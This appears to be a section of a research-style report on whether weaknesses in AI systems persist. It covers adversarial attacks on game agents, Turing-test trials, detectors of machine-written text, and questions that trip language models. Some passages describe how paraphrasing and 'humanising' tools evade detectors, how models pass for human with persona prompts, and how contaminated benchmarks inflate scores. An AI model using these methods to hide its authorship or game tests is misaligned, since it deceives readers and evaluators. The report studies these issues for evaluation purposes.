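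The attackers reliably beat their targets with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Since they weren't playing the game well in any ordinary sense, they must have won by making the targets fail. The activity inside a target's network was also very different against an attacker than against a normal opponent. Attacks worked better where the robots had more ways to move and therefore more to observe.

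Further training protected a target against the particular attacker it had faced. The researchers then ran their method again on the retrained target and found a new attacker that beat it. They reported this three years before the same thing happened with the first attacks on KataGo.

A possible remedy is to train against a population of different opponents, a simpler method similar to the league. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) found that programs trained this way resisted new attackers better than programs trained by self-play. The number of opponents needed varied by game, and larger populations could help more but required more computing power. Some self-play programs also resisted the attackers, so a program's resistance alone doesn't show that population training caused it.

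### What the short trials could measure

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their online trial did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. Opponents didn't know they were facing it, and DeepMind switched accounts to keep them from finding out. The trial was also too small to reveal a rare exploit. If one opponent in a hundred had known a trick that always worked, that trick would have caused about one of AlphaStar's 29 losses.

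Arena was a better test of exploitability, because players knew they were facing a program and could try again. But it lasted less than four days, and OpenAI did not run it again with a repaired program to see how long people would take to find the next exploit. DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete in October 2019. No later program for either game appears to have stayed open to challengers for months while its developers fixed the exploits that players found.

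Dota 2 is *untested* because no outsider is known to have searched for exploits in Rerun. OpenAI Five was *open* when OpenAI retired it, since one team could beat it repeatedly with a method that other good players could have copied. StarCraft II is also *untested*, because DeepMind changed AlphaStar substantially after MaNa's win and never gave players a sustained chance to look for a new exploit. The simulated robots were *open*, because repeating the original attack beat the repaired versions.

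## Can people and programs still expose machine-written text?

AlphaStar's online opponents mostly didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to probe it. In a Turing test, the judge knows that a machine is present. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

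A machine fails this kind of test when somebody recognises it as a machine, and an exploit is any question or measurement that reliably exposes it. Finished text, such as an essay or a news article, is a different test because the reader can't ask questions. Over the past few years, machines have become much harder to expose in conversation, while programs have become better at recognising finished text written by machines.

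### Early chatbots and their excuses

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, looked for keywords in a message and fitted parts of it into stock replies. Its best-known role was a psychotherapist. If a user typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. A therapist can answer almost anything with a question, so the program could keep talking without knowing any facts. PARRY, which Kenneth Colby's group presented in 1972, played a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and its evasive or hostile replies looked like symptoms. According to *Who are you?* (2026), Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test, but PARRY's makers tested whether judges could tell it from a real patient.

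These roles excused the programs' ignorance, but a judge could expose it by insisting on substantive answers. ELIZA couldn't answer simple factual questions, and it responded to nonsense with the same stock phrases it used for sensible remarks.

The Loebner Prize, launched in 1990, turned the Turing test into an annual contest in which judges typed to a program and a person at the same time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the organisers awarded smaller prizes every year until the contest ended in 2020, but never the grand prize, which was for a program that passed robustly. A.L.I.C.E., a successor to ELIZA, won three of the smaller prizes between 2000 and 2004. To win them it only had to beat other programs, and even a casual user could often expose it within a short conversation.

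Eugene Goostman, another regular entrant in such contests, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in his knowledge and odd grammar. The program convinced 29% of the judges at a 2012 event and 33% at another in 2014, whose organiser announced that it had passed the Turing test. The claim relied on Turing's remark that, by about the year 2000, judges would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* points out that Turing meant this as a prediction, not a pass mark.

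Language models were not immediately better than older chatbots at passing for human. In the 2023 study, judges talked to one partner at a time and took ELIZA for a person in 22% of games. The best result for GPT-3.5 was 20%, and GPT-4 ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions. Real people convinced the judges 66% of the time.

### Controlled tests with current models

The best evidence on conversation comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. In each game, a participant acting as judge saw two chats side by side, one with a machine and one with another participant, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

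Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they included the players' instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this prompt from five they had tried on seven models.

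The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the person. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%. A dash means Jones and Bergen didn't run that test.

| Machine | Prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa 3.1 | minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
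| LLaMa 3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | – | 59% |

ELIZA's low scores show that the judges weren't just guessing. When GPT-4.5 had a persona, the judges did worse than guessing, usually rejecting the real person. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

GPT-4.5 was told to play a slangy 19-year-old. Earlier programs played a patient or a foreign teenager, and this role raises the same suspicion that the machine passes because the role excuses its mistakes. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks aren't enough when the judge is also talking to a real person, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. They concede that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same role.

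Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions. Few judges tried either, so their success may reflect their skill. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily imitate human answers to these questions because their training text is full of people describing love or the feeling of wind.

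Judges were also unusually accurate when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Unlike ELIZA, which judges could recognize by its ignorance, a modern model can reveal that it is a machine by showing too much knowledge.

Each judge played only four rounds, each against a different type of machine, so nobody could learn one opponent's habits. MaNa had the same problem when he faced a new AlphaStar agent in each game. The trial therefore shows only how well untrained people do at a first encounter, and they might do much better with practice.

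### Longer conversations and expert judges

Judges still couldn't pick out GPT-5 or LLaMa when they had a fixed 15 minutes instead of five. Jones and Bergen ran this longer test with 205 new Prolific participants, and the extra time nearly tripled the number of messages. Judges did about ten points better against both LLaMa and ELIZA than the five-minute Prolific judges had, but differences of that size could easily be chance.

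Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, and all but one of their judges exposed GPT-4-Turbo. The extra time may have helped, but GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen's judges had only five minutes, and they still exposed GPT-4o in almost four games out of five when it was given a minimal prompt.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in long Finnish-language games of 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to do badly because models are trained on relatively little Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They had the model write its own role prompt so that its success wouldn't depend on their skill. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

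With only 33 firm answers, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The median judge also asked only five questions, because judges spent part of the time answering another judge's questions. Still, the test makes it very unlikely that Finnish judges could expose the model almost every time, as Temtsin and colleagues' judges did with GPT-4-Turbo.

Segersven and Henttonen also scored the judges' methods on a scale where 1 means always right, 0 means chance and −1 means always wrong. Half of the judges started with language, but judgements based on language scored −0.35, largely because judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Judgements based on the known limits and habits of language models scored 0.29.

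Expert judges may do better on their own subject. In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4. It passed as a climber in several areas but fell short on how climbing physically feels. Questions about experience did little to help Jones and Bergen's judges, perhaps because they asked about experiences that many people write about. A climber can ask about something that fewer people have described and compare the answer with their own memory.

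Judges also make mistakes in other formats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats, four to a room, and found that participants sometimes mistook a model for a person. The same paper cites an online game with more than 1.5 million users. After two minutes, players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. They talked to one partner at a time, so they couldn't compare a bot with a person in the same chat.

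People can still tell machines from humans by their speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87% of the time, and each machine voice to be human less than 38% of the time.

Machines are harder to expose in typed conversation. The judges who picked out ELIZA in roughly three games out of four did no better than chance against models with a persona, even with three times as long. Jailbreaks and nonsense may still expose these models, though. Jones and Bergen suggest testing expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback, and any of these could show that a determined judge can still identify the machine.

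### How detectors work

A detector has to judge finished text without asking questions. The oldest approach uses a language model to measure how predictable the words are. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th of n words, based on the words before it, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i).

If every word had a probability of 1/5, the perplexity would be 5, as if the writer had chosen among five equally likely words each time. A language model tends to choose words to which it assigns a high probability, so its text usually has a lower perplexity than a person's. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes how GLTR, an early tool, scores each word by its probability, its rank among the possible next words, and the model's uncertainty at that point.

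Low perplexity alone is weak evidence, because a person's legal boilerplate is predictable too. DetectGPT therefore compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself that keep the meaning:

d = ln p(text) − average of ln p(altered versions).

Suppose a machine's paragraph has a log-probability of −120 and the altered versions average −135. The difference d is 15, because almost any change makes the text less likely. A person's paragraph might score −150 and its altered versions −152, a difference of only 2. The person hadn't chosen the most likely words, so changing them barely lowers the log-probability. Binoculars, another detector of this kind, compares the predictions of two related models.

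To build a trained classifier, a developer collects human and machine texts and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The network can pick up patterns of vocabulary, structure and punctuation that perplexity misses, but it may fail on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is a trained classifier.

A watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the generator uses the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. A reader notices nothing, but a program that knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a person's text of T words should contain about T/2 of them, and the test statistic for g green words is

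z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

With 140 green words out of 200, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in roughly one human text in 100 million. If somebody rewrites the text and the count drops to 120, z falls to 2.8, which would happen by chance in about one text in 350. Watermarks also need the developer's cooperation, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

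### Accuracy and false accusations

A detector that labels every text as machine-written catches all machine-written text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of human texts the detector wrongly flags. False accusations are unacceptable in schools and forensic work, according to *AEyeDE*, so researchers often report the share of machine text a detector catches when it flags 1% of human text.

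When OpenAI released the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, it also published a classifier that was about 95% accurate. If half the test texts were human, as is usual, its false positive rate could have been as high as 10%. Detection got worse with the next generation of models. The classifier OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it six months later.

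Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written. The 2023 classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so about three in four flagged essays would be human-written.

Newer detectors have far lower error rates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that they just asked for a verdict, also caught 97% and flagged one of the human texts. At those rates the school would catch 97 of the 100 machine-written essays and most likely accuse nobody falsely. One author works for the company that makes Pangram, though the Gemini result doesn't depend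 on Pangram's product.

Other tests also found low error rates on ordinary English. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on texts by recent models. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on a cleaner source of human writing, university application essays from before ChatGPT existed, and found that they rarely labelled these essays as AI. But when the study also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts, the per-essay false positive rate rose about tenfold.

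The risk of a false accusation also grows with each essay an applicant submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who writes five essays has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of being falsely accused at least once.

General-purpose models have improved quickly as detectors. Desai and colleagues found that, on a sample of 860 documents, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). Across 61 models, accuracy correlated closely with general capability (r = 0.94). Gleave and colleagues had argued that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. For finished text, it has so far helped detection more than evasion.

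In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win a major prize, and critics mocked the magazine for trusting the answer. The prize's investigation cleared the author. Desai and colleagues think Granta tried this method only a few months too early. Checking 1,000 documents for AI writing now costs about $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

The near-zero error rates may not hold for every kind of text. Desai and colleagues excluded non-English documents from their false positive figures because they suspected some were machine translations. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested five widely downloaded free detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81% of human passages and on average rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to flag 1% of human passages in a development set, no detector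 caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

Mixed authorship is hard to detect in English too. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the machine's part in 81% of cases, and ProseLens, a trained classifier, did so in 48%. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much machine editing should count, since the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram is designed to ignore small edits, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on these documents.

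### What practised readers notice

Most untrained readers are poor at detecting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label English non-fiction articles as human or machine-written. A model had written half of the articles, each from only the title, subtitle and a few other details of a human article. Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is hardly better than guessing. They were nearly as confident as the skilled readers in the study.

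One person in the first group of five, who edited chatbot text every day, got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues therefore recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all of them did well. On the same articles, the five with this background caught 93% of the machine texts on average and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over the whole study, their majority vote was correct on 299 of 300 articles. The researchers gave them no training or feedback.

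The unskilled readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. The skilled readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognised stock sentence patterns and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says" where models tend to write "notes" or "explains". But this skill could fail when the models changed. One reader, who took informality as a sign of human writing, caught only 17% of articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those the model had tried to make sound more human.

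Russell and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use didn't predict accuracy. The type of practice may explain the difference, because Russell and colleagues selected people who worked with chatbot prose, not just people who used chatbots often. Their readers also had whole articles to study, while Jones and Bergen's judges saw short messages from models playing a character.

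### Paraphrasing

Rewriting a machine's text changes some of the word choices detectors rely on, which lowers detection rates by widely varying amounts. The table's first three columns show the share of machine articles that each method caught, out of 30 per column. "Humanised" means that the model tried to remove signs of machine writing. The false positive rate comes from 150 human articles across all five of Russell and colleagues' experiments.

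| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, humanised | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five skilled readers, majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 100% | 100% | 7% | 6.7% |

Binoculars lost the most to plain paraphrasing because it depends directly on word probabilities. The skilled readers and Pangram lost little or nothing, probably because a paraphrase keeps much of an article's structure. A version of Pangram adversarially trained on humanised text caught 97% of the humanised articles, compared with 90% for the standard version, but it wrongly flagged 10% of the human articles in that experiment instead of 7%. Each difference is only one or two articles.

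Even when a person writes up a model's ideas entirely in their own words, the ideas may be recognizable as a machine's. In Desai and colleagues' sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a machine in 98% of such texts, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

### Why the two tests give different answers

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) compared people and programs on the same text. It took 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested whether programs could identify which chat in each pair had a human witness. The original judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero was right in 89%, although it could not ask questions. The judges had seen all the text that GPTZero received, so a shortage of text can't explain their lower accuracy.

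Much of the gap came from the persona prompt, which cut the human judges' accuracy from 69% to 40%. It also cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that judged the chats, from 96% to 59%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. Slang and a shy manner changed what people paid attention to, but apparently left the statistical pattern of the word choices intact.

GPTZero had the advantage of choosing between two chats, which is easier than judging one. On single chats its accuracy was 77%. Hager and colleagues also note that the best judge models came out later than the models they were judging, so the judges may have been trained on similar text. With ELIZA, GPTZero did little better than chance, picking the right chat in 59% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time. GPTZero detects patterns typical of modern language models, so it might for a while miss text that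 a machine produced in some other way.

Model developers have little reason to remove those habits. They train models to give answers that users find helpful, and users seldom mind if software can identify the author. The European Union's AI Act even requires machine-made text to be marked so that programs can detect it. Desai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the developer of 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the clues were trivial, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing comma before the last item in a list. A developer that wanted its model's text to pass for human would presumably have removed those first.

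People who sell or use humanising tools want to avoid detection, and the older detectors failed on humanised text. The 2026 figures are mostly for text whose writers didn't try to avoid detection, so they are weaker evidence of how today's detectors would do against someone who kept revising a text until it passed.

Finished text is *open*. A cheap program can identify almost all unedited English text from current models while very rarely flagging human writing, and anyone can repeat the test. Paraphrasing makes some detectors fail, but in Russell and colleagues' trials, at least one detector and a small group of practised readers still identified nearly all the machine-written text.

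## Do questions that trip language models stop working on later models?

Judges used to expose chatbots by asking simple questions about everyday life, and critics have tested language models in the same way. Once a critic publishes a question that a model got wrong, anyone can put the same question to later models and compare the results. Most of the well-known questions stopped tripping models within a few years. New questions of the same kind have kept tripping models for longer, and a model may answer an old question correctly only because it has seen it before.

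### The lists that Marcus and Davis published

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 completed badly. When one prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. One of their prompts described a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person is dead.

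In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reran nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts on an improved version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* he counted five to seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly one marks them, and gave the model 4.5 out of 6 on the others. The next year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 correctly.

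Reruns like these exaggerate progress, because they include only questions that an earlier model failed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a critic publishes the 50 or so that it got wrong. On a second try, the same model will get about 25 of those right, so its score will rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

This probably accounts for some of Alexander's result. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, and most prompts appear twice because Marcus and Davis tried two settings that control how randomly GPT-3 chooses its words. At least two of the six failures that Alexander reran had an acceptable answer at the other setting. For example, at one setting GPT-3 tried to get a wide dining table through a doorway by sawing the door in half, but at the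 other it suggested taking the table apart.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, found much less improvement when they reran 80 of the 157 tests from 2020. GPT-3 had succeeded in 71 of the 157 (45%), and the newer version succeeded in 40 of the 80 (50%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

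Neither percentage is a good measure of GPT-3's general common sense, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard and dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 handled well. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless".

Luck and selection can't explain GPT-4's result, though. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

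Some of the original failures also came from the form of the question. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a sensible continuation isn't always the answer the questioner wanted. The model Alexander tested completed a story about keys left in a pub by putting them in the narrator's purse. When he asked directly where the keys were, it put them on the table in the bar. A user in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* presented questions from earlier failures as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 answered all of them correctly.

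### Three explanations for a repaired answer

A later model may answer an old question correctly because it is better at that kind of question. Its training text may instead have included the published question, perhaps by accident, since developers collect much of that text from the web. Or the developer may have deliberately patched that failure.

Reworded and newly written questions help to separate these explanations. A model that has improved in general should do about as well on new questions as on the old one, while a model that only remembers the published question should fail on new ones that are no harder. A narrow patch should produce much the same results as memorization, so telling a patch from accidental training requires evidence about what the developer did.

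*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a clear case of training on published questions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten coding problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The paper also describes a test in which Claude 3.5 produced memorised answers to broken security exercises. Broken exercises are a useful check for memorisation because ability alone can't produce the expected answer. Outsiders can rarely check the training data, and the paper found that developers had published enough information about the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 language models.

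Famous psychology experiments have the same problem. In a false-belief test, someone moves an object while another person is away, and a child must say where that person will look for it. GPT-3 did well on the classic versions. Marcus and Davis pointed out in Communications of the ACM that the two original papers had been cited more than 11,000 times, so GPT-3's training data almost certainly included descriptions of the tests. The psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the wording could make GPT-3 fail. In another variation, somebody moved a reader's bookmark without her knowledge, and ChatGPT failed to infer that she would expect to find it where she had left it.

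Marcus and Davis suspected that their own examples had entered the training data too. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* objected that the published articles contained GPT-3's bad answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model to give good ones. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had also tried a similar question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. These checks were few and informal, but they suggest that the better answers to those 15 questions came from general improvement.

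The best-known accusation of deliberate patching, since discredited, came from the economist Gary Smith. In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory answers. When he asked twice more in March, it advised against it both times. Other weak answers improved overnight, and Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting them. He noticed that a slightly different question could bring the evasive answers back, as would be expected from a narrow patch.

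*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blog post, first endorsed the accusation that OpenAI hired people to edit GPT-3's answers, but was later corrected. OpenAI denied the accusation, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. About 40 contractors had helped to train a newer version of GPT-3, but they wrote and ranked examples for general training. Chance may explain the overnight repairs, since a reader who asked the same model several times in a row whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat got both good and bad answers.

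### Winograd schemas

A few published failures can't measure progress precisely, so researchers have also built large test sets around problems that models often got wrong. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one of the most influential in 2011, made up of Winograd schemas. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word scores 50% on average.

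No program did much better than chance in a 2016 Winograd schema contest. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1%, to 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Accuracy rose from barely above chance to nearly human in less than two years.

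Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Marcus, concluded that a program didn't need common sense to pass, contrary to what Levesque and his collaborators had expected. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that a prize for this one kind of sentence would only attract clever tricks for solving it. Many of the sentences had been on the web for years, and one large collection of training text contains 58% of them. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and never published them. Testing a model on them could show how much of its success depends on having seen the questions.

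WinoGrande, a 2019 set of about 44,000 similar questions, was designed to be harder to answer with tricks. An algorithm removed questions that a program could answer from superficial word patterns. The best model initially scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, rewrote the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank to be filled came at the end of the sentence. The largest Llama 2 model, from Meta, scored 78% on the originals and 70% on the rewritten versions. Half of all blind guesses would be right, so those figures understate the drop. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

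k + (1 − k)/2,

which makes k equal to twice the accuracy minus 1. For this model k falls from 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56 to 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. About 71% of its apparent knowledge therefore survived the rewording. If it had only memorised the original sentences, k would have fallen to about zero, and if the wording had made no difference, k would have stayed at 0.56. The smallest Llama 2 model kept only 42%, since its accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

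Gevers and colleagues searched training data for the questions and found that exposure made little difference, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain the loss. The models may instead have relied on familiar sentence patterns. The scoring method also changed, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the words after the blank in the original sentences, but to the answer itself in the rewritten ones.

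Smaller rewordings lower accuracy less. *MERGE* (2025) replaced individual expressions in questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Models got 97% of the variants right when they had answered the original question correctly, and about 80% when they had answered it wrongly. Many failures therefore depended on particular wording, and a critic who published only the original questions that models failed would have made the weakness look more general than it was.

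### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write questions that fooled a model, trained a stronger model on the results, and repeated the process for three rounds. The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must decide from a short passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

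The writers saw the model's answer after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the others. Other people checked the questions that fooled it. These are adaptive attacks by people with no special training. The median number of tries rose from two in the first round to four in the second and third. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, then rose slightly to 8.6% when the researchers added more varied passages. In the last round, writers still took a median of less than three minutes to produce a confirmed error.

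Training on one round's questions did little to help a model answer later ones. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, on the first round. Its accuracy on that round's test questions rose to 44.2% from zero, where it had started because the questions were selected as ones it got wrong. Its accuracy on the third round rose only from 28.8% to 29.3%, still below the 33% expected from guessing. Training on all three rounds raised third-round accuracy to 46.1%. The later questions were harder because they were written to fool stronger models, but the pattern resembles KataGo's trouble with new variants of the ring attack.

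The best of the first models scored 48.3% on the third round. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested much larger models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and none exceeded 70%. They found no sign that exposure to the questions had inflated the scores. The scores probably understate what these models could do, because the researchers tested versions that had not been trained to follow instructions and took the most probable letter as the answer, without letting the model reason first.

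Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. On an easier inference test, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's mistakes and found some ambiguity in every one. *MERGE* found 30 questions that every model it tested got wrong, and people had disagreed substantially about the answers to two thirds of them.

| Questions | First result | Later result | Time between |
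|---|---|---|---|
| Nine GPT-2 failures | 0 of 9 (January 2020) | 9 of 9, GPT-4 (2023) | 3 years |
| Six GPT-3 failures | 0 of 6 (August 2020) | 6 of 6, GPT-4 (2023) | under 3 years |
| Winograd schemas | near 50% (2016) | 90.1% (November 2019) | 3 years |
| WinoGrande | 79.1% (2019) | 87.5%, GPT-4 (2023) | 4 years |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 48.3% (2019) | at most 70%, Llama 3.1 (2024) | 5 years |

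The questions that people wrote while watching a model's answers stayed effective longest. None of the later results comes from a 2025 or 2026 model, so the table shows how quickly these questions became less effective, but not how many still work.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Failures that get worse as models grow would be the hardest kind for general improvement to remove. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022, rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tested these tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute. Accuracy kept falling on only four of the eleven, while on six it fell and then rose again in the largest models. A downward trend across one period's models was therefore a poor predictor of how later models would perform.

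### What newer models still get wrong

Marcus accepted that individual answers had improved. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his 2022 reply to Alexander, he argued that the general weaknesses remained and that he and Davis would still find plenty of failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander agreed in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that they would and declined to bet against it. He had claimed only that particular faults would disappear, so the two predictions were compatible. Both fit what happened to GPT-3, which answered more of the old questions in 2022 but failed new ones that Davis quickly found. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis admits to choosing failures to some extent and says he left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

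After researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning, Davis got the method to fail on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow would take that long to be born.

GPT-4 had trouble counting words and letters. When a user asked for the third letter of the third word of the question, it picked the wrong word. Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* mostly blamed the way language models receive text, as chunks of several letters, which would make spelling hard to work out however well the model reasoned. One thought the models were already getting better at counting from the start of a sentence, but not from the end.

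Davis's later tests give a rough idea of how much the questions that trip models have changed. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests of rhyme and metre in 2024, and of high-school and undergraduate mathematics in 2025. But leading models still failed some simpler questions in 2025, including elementary arithmetic word problems, and some kinds of problem tripped them consistently. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, after removing faulty and ambiguous questions from 15 popular tests so that a wrong answer would be the model's mistake.

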